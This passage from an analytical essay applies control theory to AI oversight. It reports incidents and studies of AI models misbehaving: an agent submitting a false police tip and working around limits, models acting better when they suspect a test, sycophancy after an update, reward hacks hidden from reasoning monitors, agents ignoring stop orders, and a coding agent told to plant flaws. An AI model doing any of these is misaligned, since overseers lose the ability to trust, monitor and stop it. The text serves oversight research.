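One question about Ashby's law is whether a regulator has to match all of a system's variety. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies six principles from cybernetics to AI agents, meaning language models that use tools over many steps. It states the law as requiring the regulator's variety to be at least as large as the environment's, and omits the condition about repeated outcomes. It requires both an agent's range of actions and its range of internal states to match the variety of its environment.

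No useful agent could meet this requirement if it were taken literally. An agent that books flights on the web faces more possible pages than it could represent, and nearly all the differences between them are irrelevant to its task. Wang and colleagues' examples are more reasonable than the formula. An agent that can only click and type can't use a page that requires dragging, and one that can only edit text can't repair a broken software installation. In each case a distinction that matters to the task lacks a matching action. An engineer would find the gap by listing what the task requires, without calculating an entropy. Wang and colleagues also recommend that agents normally work within a compressed, task-relevant part of the full range.

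*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) builds this restriction into its definition of control. It proposes that being in control means being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided the goals wouldn't come about anyway. Requisite variety is one of four conditions for control, alongside the ability to set and change goals, a working control loop, and subsystems whose goals are sufficiently aligned. A regulator needs only enough variety to deal with the disturbances that get in the way of its goals.

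On this definition, control comes in degrees, always belongs to someone in particular, and need not be control over the AI. People can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example when AI-generated evidence overwhelms a court that has no more judges than before. The court then faces more variety in its environment without gaining any of its own. The definition sets no threshold for "reliably", leaving that to whoever sets the goal, but it does require people to state which goal they mean.

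Other recent work also treats control as more than a yes-or-no matter. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) grades loss of control by how many people it harms, how badly it harms them, and how hard it is to stop. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control, which acts beforehand or in real time, from oversight, and argues that people often confuse the two. A theorem about real-time control doesn't automatically apply to an audit after the event.

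The power to reject answers shows why it matters which variety one counts. A language model that writes a 1,000-word answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 words could in principle produce 10^5,000 different answers, or about 16,600 bits of variety. A reviewer who can only approve or reject has 1 bit. That is too little under the slogan version of Ashby's law, but the condition in the proof does not hold here, because rejection has the same result for every answer, which is that nobody receives it. The reviewer can therefore block any number of bad answers with the same response, if it comes before they have an effect.

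The reviewer still needs to know which answers to reject. If one in 1,000 is harmful, perfect verdicts carry an average of about 0.011 bits per answer, a tiny fraction of the 16,600. As with the data-rate theorem, the theoretical minimum is very small, and the difficulty lies in what the bound doesn't measure. Recognising a harmful answer may take expertise or computation that the reviewer doesn't have.

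### "Do any of them actually tell us anything?"

Anders Sandberg, a researcher known for work on existential risk, put this question about theoretical limits to control in the title of a talk for a June 2025 workshop at the University of Louisville. Horizon Omega's *Limits to Control Workshop* lists Yampolskiy and Landry among the participants. We can learn something from the three theorems here, but rarely how much control a particular AI system needs.

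One obstacle is measuring a system's entropy, which depends on how finely its states are divided. Reading a thermometer to a hundredth of a degree instead of a whole degree can add more than 6 bits to the uncertainty about a room's temperature, but the room is no harder to heat. There is no agreed list of states to count for an AI system acting in the world. Stein's calculation for the X-29 needed three numbers, and engineers could check the result against flight tests. Nobody has comparable numbers for the variety of an AI system and its overseers.

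Even when the quantities can be estimated, simpler figures are usually more helpful. Suppose testers give a reviewer 1,000 AI-generated answers, 100 of them harmful, and the reviewer rejects half of the harmful ones and 5 per cent of the rest. The verdicts then provide about 0.10 of the 0.47 bits per answer needed to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. The two rejection rates are more useful because they show separately how often the reviewer accepts harmful answers and how often the reviewer rejects harmless ones.

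The theorems are most useful for identifying arrangements that can't work at all. If a reviewer approves everything, or rejects at random, the verdicts carry no information about the answers, so the review can't correct anything selectively. The same is true of a monitor whose alarms are unrelated to what the AI does. No amount of authority or computing power makes up for the missing information. The theorems also point to possible remedies: better information, a wider range of responses, or a system that needs less correction.

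The third remedy includes making an AI that accepts correction. A commenter on the forum version of *Limits to Control Workshop* suggested that whether an AI wants people to control it is a key part of the question. An organiser replied that the proposed talks focused more on the agent's environment, and that relying on an agent's cooperation would feel unsafe without very strong reasons to believe it was honest. A cooperative AI could handle most disturbances itself and leave people to deal with a few exceptions, but they would then need a way to check that it was still cooperating.

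According to Horizon Omega's *HΩ 2025 Review*, the workshop's participants wrote a public statement arguing that reliable control becomes impossible in principle as AI systems approach full autonomy. They also called for urgent work to map the unknown thresholds at which this happens. Without knowing those thresholds, a developer or regulator can't tell whether the next system would cross one.

Sandberg has proposed a toy model that might produce such thresholds. It represents the AI and the component meant to keep it aligned as functions on strings of bits. The functions vary in complexity and in how thoroughly they mix their inputs, and the question is how hard it becomes to find an alignment component that keeps the AI's output as desired. The workshop's reading list described a paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron as forthcoming, but it does not appear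 to have been published as of early December 2026.

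## Sensing, modelling and actuation in the oversight of AI systems

Companies that deploy AI models already run feedback loops around them. An analyst can examine these loops part by part, as accident investigators do, without settling whether advanced AI is controllable in principle.

| Part of the loop | In the oversight of a deployed AI model |
|---|---|
| Plant | The model with its instructions and tools, and arguably its users |
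| Sensors | Evaluations before release, then automatic monitors and user complaints |
| Controller | The developer's staff, and any rules they have automated |
| Controller's model | What the developers expect an update or an instruction to do |
| Actuators | Blocking an action, changing instructions, retraining, rollback, withdrawal |

The comparison with control engineering is exact in places. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier that checks for a model's attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before execution, ends the task and alerts a person. This is a protection system like a reactor's automatic trip. Engineers can measure its delay, missed detections and false alarms in the usual way.

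### No agreed state, no known pole

Most feedback control theory starts with a list of state variables and an equation for how they change. A language model's state is its parameters plus the text it is processing. The developer can read all of these numbers exactly, so the model is observable in Kalman's sense. But no single number represents flattery or dishonesty, the kinds of behaviour overseers want to control. Two companies that measure "sycophancy" with their own test questions may be measuring different things.

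Without agreed variables, nobody can write down the dynamics. There is no known unstable pole p for flattery, so Bode's integral and the e^(pd) bound cannot be applied to it. The small-gain condition requires an upper bound on model error, which no developer can currently provide for untested inputs.

AI developers have some advantages over aircraft designers. They can copy the system they are trying to control, give many copies the same input and compare the results. They can also save a version of the system and restore it later, which is impossible with a crashed aircraft.

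Unlike a conventional plant, an AI system may also respond to being measured. Upstox reports Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned about whether it was being tested, and generally complied better with safety expectations when it suspected it was. Anthropic called the effect moderate and did not think it was hiding important problems, because the company also used interpretability tools and monitored the model in pilot deployments. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi judged awareness of being tested to be much higher in Google's newer model and found mixed evidence on how much it mattered.

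A test can change an AI model's behaviour if the model detects it, much as a cold thermometer cools the bath it measures. The thermometer's effect is predictable, so the user can subtract it. To correct a test result in the same way, developers would need to know how the model behaves when it does not detect a test, which is what the test was meant to find out. They could measure its behaviour in real use instead, but only after release.

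### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One complete cycle of the feedback loop is unusually well documented. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning, which is a feedback loop. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

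The new version did well on OpenAI's standard test questions and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none named sycophancy as the reason, and none of the checks required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the good test results against a few testers' concerns, and it launched the update.

The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured users' approval, as did the new reward signal. A model that had learned to please people would score well on both, much as two sensors of the same design can give the same wrong reading. The expert testers were the nearest equivalent to a sensor of a different design, and OpenAI later wrote that it should have paid closer attention to them.

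| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins to roll out the update |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Saturday and Sunday | Staff watch early usage and feedback, and by Sunday they see that the behaviour is unacceptable |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the model's standing instructions, which reduces the problem |
| Monday 28 April | It begins to restore the previous version |
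| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the old version back, and OpenAI expects to finish for paying users later that day |

The Tuesday entry comes from a message by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The fault was public by then, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports of the model supporting outright delusions. In one case, first reported by Bloomberg and retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user posed as someone with an eating disorder, and ChatGPT gave affirmations praising hunger.

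The first correction came about three and a half days after the rollout began, and the full reversal took about five days. The rollback itself took only about 24 hours of that, partly because OpenAI wanted to avoid destabilising the service. OpenAI spent most of the remaining time noticing the fault and deciding that it was serious. It had two actuators, new instructions and the rollback. The new instructions worked within hours but only partly, while the rollback was slower but removed the faulty version altogether.

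OpenAI could roll back the GPT-4o update because the previous version still existed and people already knew how it behaved. The rollback restored the earlier model but could not undo anything users had done on the updated model's advice. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) puts the number of active users at 500 million. Whether the feedback loop returned the plant to its earlier state therefore depends on whether the plant includes those users.

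OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behavioural faults block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to introduce an optional trial phase for some updates. These are mostly better sensors and a better rule for acting on their readings. The company also admitted to a modelling error. It had expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce it in advance or say much about it in the release notes.

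### A false police tip, found 72 days later

The GPT-4o fault was easy to notice because it affected ordinary conversations with millions of people. A single wrong action by an AI agent can go unnoticed for much longer.

Late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

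Claude was working through an automated exercise, making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and performing them. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The list was in effect the designers' model of what could go wrong, and it was incomplete. Anthropic judged from the transcript that Claude was producing sample content and was not trying to deceive anyone, so a monitor that checked only for signs of deceptive intent might not have flagged it.

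Anthropic found the submission 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police had not known about it, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip never reached investigators because the website had marked it as spam, though officials have not explained why it did so. The spam filter limited the harm, but Anthropic had not built it and could not have counted on it.

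Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic then ended the automated process and added a validation step for future tests. The remedy was simple once someone had noticed the problem, so nearly all of the delay came from sensing.

The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company rated their real-world impact as minimal. It attributed most of the incidents to persistence, in which the model works around an obstacle when it should stop. Some also involved a misunderstanding of the situation. In one run, Search Engine Journal reports, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

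Developers can be wrong about the situation too. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers a separate and more serious set of incidents, in cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet, so every judgement about which actions were harmless relied on a false description of the plant.

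Detection is slow because there are so many transcripts to check. If an automatic monitor raised a false alarm on one harmless transcript in 10,000, it would raise about 48,000 false alarms over 481 million transcripts. At five minutes each, one person would need around 4,000 hours, or two working years, to check them. Developers can cut that workload by raising the threshold for an alarm, but then they will miss more real incidents.

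Anthropic also changed the possible consequences of a missed detection. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. It is also removing or repairing training environments that reward models for working around restrictions. Both measures change the plant, as the extra absorbers did in the RBMK reactors. The company also tested its new blocking tools on the reported incidents, and the tools stopped all of them. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about new kinds of incident because the designers already knew about the ones in the test.

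### When training acts on the gauge

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers monitor this text for problems such as *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended.

In October 2026 Google described what happened when a training penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduced the company's safety work on the model, and the details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

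| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Frequency of words associated with reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the run would have produced 100 shortcuts in a fixed set of tasks at the start, and that the features in the second row track the number of shortcuts. About 11 of the 100 would have been silent, meaning that a reader of the reasoning could not find them. By the end there would have been 126 shortcuts, and the number of silent ones would have roughly quadrupled, to about 46. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

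A thermostat mounted right above a radiator fails in a similar way. The radiator warms the thermometer to the target temperature, and the heating switches off while the room is still cold. Feedback reduces the measured error by whatever route is easiest, so if the actuator can affect the sensor directly, the loop may correct the reading without correcting the plant.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that second run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the fall in the first. One small run with one comparison can show the direction of an effect, but the size of the effect could be quite different in a large production model.

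Monitors should therefore be kept out of the automatic training loop. In its report, as thezvi quotes it, Google commits to not training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. It does use what they find to repair faulty training environments. The monitors' findings therefore still affect the model, but more slowly, because people look for a cause first. This also leaves some pressure on the model's written reasoning, since any training that changes a model's behaviour may change how it writes. thezvi thinks such indirect pressure may be one reason monitoring written reasoning is getting harder.

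Another approach is to measure the model's internal activity, which training does not shape for people to read. Google uses probes of this activity as one of its safeguards while the model is in use, according to thezvi. The activity is hard to interpret, and if a company trained against such probes, the radiator problem could return.

### Steering a language model with prompts

Control theorists have also studied language models directly, and the easiest input to study is the prompt. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Aman Bhargava and colleagues treated the text so far as the state, a few added tokens (words or fragments of words) as the control input, and the next token as the output. They asked which outputs the model could reach with some choice of input.

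"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" reports a search for prompts of up to ten tokens that, placed in front of a Wikipedia passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. On three open models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, the search succeeded in more than 97 per cent of cases when the chosen token was the passage's true next token, and in at least 85 per cent when it was one of the 75 tokens the model had originally rated most likely. Short prompts could sometimes make even the least likely token the most likely. The paper also proves an upper limit on the set of reachable outputs for self-attention, a central component of these models.

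These models are therefore highly steerable in the narrow sense that some input can usually make them produce a single chosen token. As with the four water tanks, this is little evidence of useful control. Bhargava and colleagues had a known target and could search through many prompts, while a developer writes one set of instructions for millions of future conversations. An overseer usually also wants certain outputs never to occur. Users' prompts, which are disturbances in control terms, enter through the same channel as the developer's commands, so if short prompts can produce almost any output, users' prompts can too.

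### Perrier's case for formal control theory

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Perrier complains that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise, and that nobody has a clear account of how different safety methods interact. To address the lack of such an account, Perrier proposes a stack of ten layers, from physical hardware through training and behaviour up to society, each with its own measurements and controls. An intervention in one layer becomes a disturbance or a constraint for the next.

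A small model of two layers illustrates the idea. Let w be the list of the AI model's parameters, u the change that training makes at each step, and y a single score for behaviour, such as toxicity:

w(next) = w − u + noise

y = c·w + noise

The list c contains a known weight for every parameter. Since the equations are linear and the noise is Gaussian, an engineer can apply LQG, the optimal method that Doyle examined in 1978.

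Even if every assumption held, this toy plant would have a serious sensing problem. Training can move the parameters in any direction, so the plant is controllable, but the score reveals movement only along the direction c defines. With a billion parameters, that leaves 999,999,999 independent directions in which noise can accumulate without affecting the score. A thousand tests would reveal movement in at most a thousand independent directions. Most of the hidden movement might be harmless, but nothing in the toy model distinguishes harmless movement from harmful movement.

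The assumptions are also far from reality. In an actual network, the effect of one parameter depends on all the others, so there is no fixed c, and how parameters produce behaviour is still an unsolved problem. LQG also has no guaranteed margin against errors in its model of the system.

Perrier presents this as a toy example and anticipates the objection that formal methods cannot cope with systems this complicated. Perrier's answer is stochastic control, which can aim for safety with high probability where certainty is out of reach. That aim would be reasonable if the probabilities were known. At present, the strongest part of Perrier's case is probably that writing the equations would force people to state what the sensor measures and what the actuator changes.

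### Whether an agent stops when told to

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, call a deployed AI system controllable if it reliably yields when somebody with authority tells it to stop, change direction or stay within a restriction, while remaining useful the rest of the time. This differs from Kalman's definition, under which a plant is controllable if, for any state, some input can take it there. A system might be controllable in Kalman's sense and still fail to respond to the stop button, because some other input could have stopped it.

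They argue that this property needs its own tests, since a model with good values on average may still fail to stop on a particular occasion. Their benchmark has 900 high-risk tasks, each of which combines a goal with a stated limit on how the agent may pursue it. The agent fails if it continues along the prohibited path. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded by stronger models, failed on 63 per cent of the tasks. Two sets of add-on safety skills reduced the failure rate to 58 and 59 per cent. Agents often acknowledged the restriction and added cautious language, but kept making progress towards the forbidden goal.

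The benchmark's tasks were generated with adversarial methods and selected for conflict, so these figures are not failure rates for everyday use. The safeguards were also additions to the agent, so the experiment mainly tested whether more instructions make an agent more obedient. It did not test an actuator that works whether or not the agent obeys, such as one that withdraws its access to a tool. Li and colleagues recommend a mechanism of this kind, in which every action must pass through a separate layer that stores earlier stop orders and keeps a log for auditors. They do not claim that anyone has built a complete version.

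At Three Mile Island, an indicator light showed whether the relief valve had been commanded to close, not whether it had actually closed. Similarly, if an overseer instructs an AI agent to stop and the only evidence that it did is the agent's own acknowledgement, the overseer has not confirmed that it stopped.

### An oversight rule whose guarantee weakens with delay

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have proved a guarantee for a complete oversight loop. At each step, an AI agent proposes several actions and scores them by usefulness, U. One of the options is always a cautious fallback, such as doing nothing. A group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models, scores the same options. The penalty Δ is the total difference between their scores for an action and their scores for the fallback. The system picks the action with the highest value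 of

U − λΔ

where λ sets how cautious the system is. After each action somebody records a loss between 0 and 1, with 1 for a full failure, and the system updates λ:

λ(next) = λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the failure rate the operator is willing to accept and η is the size of the adjustment. This is *integral control*, which adds up past errors and corrects in proportion to the total. A thermostat that turned the heating up a little for every minute the room had been too cold would work the same way.

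The proof is short:

1. After n actions, λ has changed by η × (total loss − αn).
2. Above some threshold λ*, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness, so the system always picks the fallback. The fallback causes no loss, so λ stops rising and can overshoot λ* by at most η.
3. If λ started at λ₀, it follows that the average loss is at most α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/n.

If the record of a loss arrives up to D actions late, the system may make that many more choices before it reacts. The bound becomes

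average loss ≤ α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1 + D)/n

Suppose the target is 5 per cent and the terms other than D add up to 10:

| Actions so far | Bound without delay | Bound when losses arrive 100 actions late |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| 100,000 | 5.01% | 5.11% |

In Overman and Bayati's result, the effect of delay fades with time, and doubling the delay only doubles the extra term, whereas doubling the delay for an unstable plant squares the minimum peak of T. Their result is much milder because it assumes that no single loss can exceed 1, however long the system takes to react, and that the fallback is safe from every state. Waiting therefore doesn't raise the maximum loss at any step or make the fallback unsafe.

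Even this mild bound is demanding when detection is slow. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and losses come to light after 72 days, as the false police tip did, then D is 72,000. The extra term falls below one percentage point only after 7.2 million actions, or about 20 years.

Overman and Bayati tested the rule on 300 real software problems. A coding agent wrote three solutions to each, and in about half the cases the experimenters had secretly told it to plant a flaw in the most thorough one. Ten calls to a weaker model served as overseers. The system accepted a flawed solution in 5.0 per cent of cases when the target was 5 per cent, and in 17 per cent when the target was 20 per cent. Always choosing the most thorough solution would have resulted in accepting a flawed one in 55 per cent of cases.

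Improving safety reduced the share of problems solved. At the 5 per cent target, the system solved 14.3 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for always choosing the fallback and 29 per cent for always choosing the most thorough solution. Performance fell less in a text-based game with ethical choices. At a target of 15 per cent, the system cut violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent and earned about the same reward.

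The experimenters had decided which solutions would contain a flaw, so the loop received a perfect measurement after every action. In real use, a fallible monitor would supply the loss. Random errors that average out to zero do little damage, and Overman and Bayati prove that their effect fades. Missed failures do not average out, so if a monitor misses 36.4 per cent of them, the share of silent shortcuts at the end of Google's run, the system will hold detected failures to 5 per cent while the true rate can settle near 7.9 per cent. If the monitor misses 11.2 per cent, the share at the start of that run, the true rate can settle near 5.6 per cent.

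The guarantee concerns an average, so Overman and Bayati say the rule is less suited to very rare catastrophes and should be used alongside checks on individual actions. A disaster would count as a loss of 1, the same as any other failure.

The assumption that the fallback is safe deserves at least as much attention. At Chernobyl the fallback was the shutdown button, but by the time an operator pressed it, the reactor was in a state where doing so raised its power. Doing nothing is usually safe for a coding agent that has not yet submitted anything, but if an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's patient records to a new system, stopping could be the most harmful option available. Somebody has to work out whether stopping would be safe before the agent starts the move.

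## How fast correction must be when AI capabilities grow quickly

Delay does little damage to an oversight rule like Overman and Bayati's, because the rule assumes that no single failure can cause more than a fixed loss. That assumption is harder to defend if AI systems become much more capable while overseers are still working out how to correct the previous version. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, raised this problem in 1960.

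### Slow people and fast machines

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argued that people cannot always interfere with a machine they have built, contrary to common belief. A machine that works faster than people may finish its task long before anyone understands how, and by then criticism is too late to matter. Wiener compared this to a driver who sees a wall but hits it before their reaction takes effect. Machines were already surpassing their makers in small ways. A checkers program that learned from its own games could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

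People who can stop a machine also need to learn in time that they should, because human action is itself a feedback loop. Wiener's example is a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but can't stand up because no signals come back about the position of the legs. Similarly, the owner of an automated bottle factory may go bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Wiener concluded that human understanding has to develop as fast as the machines' performance. If a machine acts too fast and irrevocably for anyone to intervene, people need to be sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they want.

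The physicist Anthony Aguirre applies the argument to superintelligence in *Control Inversion* (2025), which imagines a CEO who lives at a fiftieth of the company's speed, so that a week's holiday for the CEO lasts almost a year for the company. In Clark's (2025) summary of the story in *Import AI 435*, well-meaning staff find ways around the CEO so that the company can run in real time. Aguirre argues that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would make human control impossible or meaningless.

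But a difference in speed doesn't remove control by itself. The X-29's pilot was much too slow to stabilise the aircraft and still decided where it went, because a flight computer kept it stable. Similarly, the slow CEO needs fast subordinates whose reliability somebody has checked. Aguirre accepts that controlled superintelligence might be achievable in theory, through formally verified systems whose developers expand their capability gradually, but thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current practice.

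*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a statement of research priorities, defines control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop. A human overseer can intervene only as fast as they can read and think. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight is difficult when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, especially when they interact with one another, and that kill switches and rollbacks may not help once an agent has done something irreversible. Slowing agents enough for people to follow them would remove much of the reason for using them.

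### The delay bound as an analogy

For an unstable plant, the bound e^(pd) is the factor by which a deviation grows before any correction can reach it. It is easier to apply to AI in terms of doubling times. If a harmful deviation doubles every D months and correction takes d months, the deviation first grows by a factor of

2^(d/D)

Suppose D, the doubling time, is 4 months. The deviation then grows by a factor of about 1.7 if correction takes 3 months, and by a factor of 8 if it takes 12. In a linear loop, the largest tolerable model error would be the reciprocal of that factor. Overseers who need 3 months could therefore misjudge the effect of their corrections by up to about 59 per cent, while those who need 12 months could misjudge it by only 12.5 per cent.

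The table gives the growth factor for other cases, with the tolerable error in brackets.

| Time to correct | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 (92%) | 1.2 (84%) | 1.4 (71%) |
| 3 months | 1.3 (77%) | 1.7 (59%) | 2.8 (35%) |
| 6 months | 1.7 (59%) | 2.8 (35%) | 8 (12.5%) |
| 12 months | 2.8 (35%) | 8 (12.5%) | 64 (1.6%) |

Only the ratio of d to D matters, so halving the delay helps exactly as much as halving the rate of growth.

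The delay d runs from the start of the fault until the correction takes effect, and includes detection, investigation, the decision and the repair. If capabilities doubled every four months, they would grow by a factor of only 1.03 in the five days OpenAI took to reverse the GPT-4o update. They would grow by a factor of 64 if the correction were a law that took two years. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also criticizes the slowness of political institutions, comparing them to Tolkien's Treebeard.

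Delays also add up when information has to pass through several organisations. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes oversight of frontier AI as nested, with society relying on governments, governments on laboratories, and boards on executives. If three of these levels acted in turn and each took four months, a deviation that doubles every four months would double three times.

### Where the analogy fails

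The relevant quantity is something like the gap between what models can do and what their safeguards can handle. Capability itself is not a deviation from a set point, because nobody is trying to bring it back to zero and a more capable model doesn't necessarily behave worse. Suppose capability and safeguards both double every four months, but the safeguards run three months behind. The models would always be about 1.7 times as capable as the ones the safeguards were built for. That ratio may be dangerous, but it stays constant, whereas an uncorrected deviation in an unstable plant keeps growing.

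Growth could be faster than exponential. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, starting at four months, all of them fit into eight months, and a correction that takes a year would come too late. Growth could also slow down. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that even a superintelligent system would have to wait for physical experiments, so its competence would increase in a "slow explosion" over months to years. This is plausible for medicine or manufacturing, but less reassuring for mathematics and much AI research, where a computer can do the testing.

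Harm may also arrive in a single step. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, relates the abilities of OpenAI's models to their *log-perplexity*, or *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Fluent conversation appeared at about 0.99, productive step-by-step reasoning at about 0.91, and transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. Nobody could predict that these abilities would appear at those values. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects more abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. If a new ability immediately makes an irreversible disaster possible, a feedback loop has no smaller deviation to correct first, however short its delay.

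However, institutions can act on a forecast before a deviation occurs, as an insulin pump does when its user announces a meal. The delay bound doesn't apply to this kind of feedforward. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends bounded permissions, automated monitoring and tested response procedures, so that people need not approve every action. It also warns that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. Acting in advance requires a good forecast, though, and the insulin simulations showed how much harm a wrong model can do. A developer that doesn't know which abilities will appear next can't write a specific safeguard for each, but it can still restrict what a new model has access to.

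The formula is therefore a way of thinking about timing, and nobody should use its percentages as safety requirements for an AI company.

### How fast capabilities are growing

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their *time horizon*, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks the models can complete. It originally estimated that the horizon doubled every 7 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, puts the doubling time for more recent models at about 3.5 months. If harm grew at the same rate as the time horizon, a year's delay in correction would multiply the harm by 3.3 at the old rate and by about 11 at the new one.

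There is little reason to expect harm to follow the time horizon so closely, and the benchmark may overstate growth in practical ability. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with data on OpenAI's internal use of AI. From June to October, the length of real tasks that the models completed with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

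The newest figures, on pretraining, come from *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of 13 OpenAI models. It found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. The faster fall shortens the time between the thresholds at which new abilities might appear, but it doesn't give a value for D, because a fall in loss isn't a doubling of anything an overseer has to correct.

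Whether the acceleration will last is disputed. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, which would produce a one-off jump. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation.

A second METR study examined Anthropic from inside the company. Its central estimate is that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that the researchers think greater use of AI in research and development could account for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

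If better models speed up the research that produces better models, the output feeds back into its own growth, and D keeps getting shorter. This feedback is the part of AI development that most resembles a real unstable plant. Researchers call the extreme case, in which AI builds its own successors, *recursive self-improvement*.

But *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the pace of progress in OpenAI's models also doubled in 2024, when AI agents were not yet good enough to explain it. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025. At both companies, progress was roughly steady before and after the doubling, which would fit a single gain from training models to reason that reached the two companies at different times. If so, D has fallen once and may stay where it is. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also attributes the acceleration it found, in three of four capability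 measures, to reasoning models, but it appeared in April and doesn't cover what has happened since.

For oversight, the cause of the rapid growth matters more than its current speed. Overseers can plan for a fixed doubling time of four months, but if the doubling time keeps shrinking, any oversight process of fixed length will eventually be too slow. Measurements may not soon show which is happening, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

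### Slowing the growth or shortening the loop

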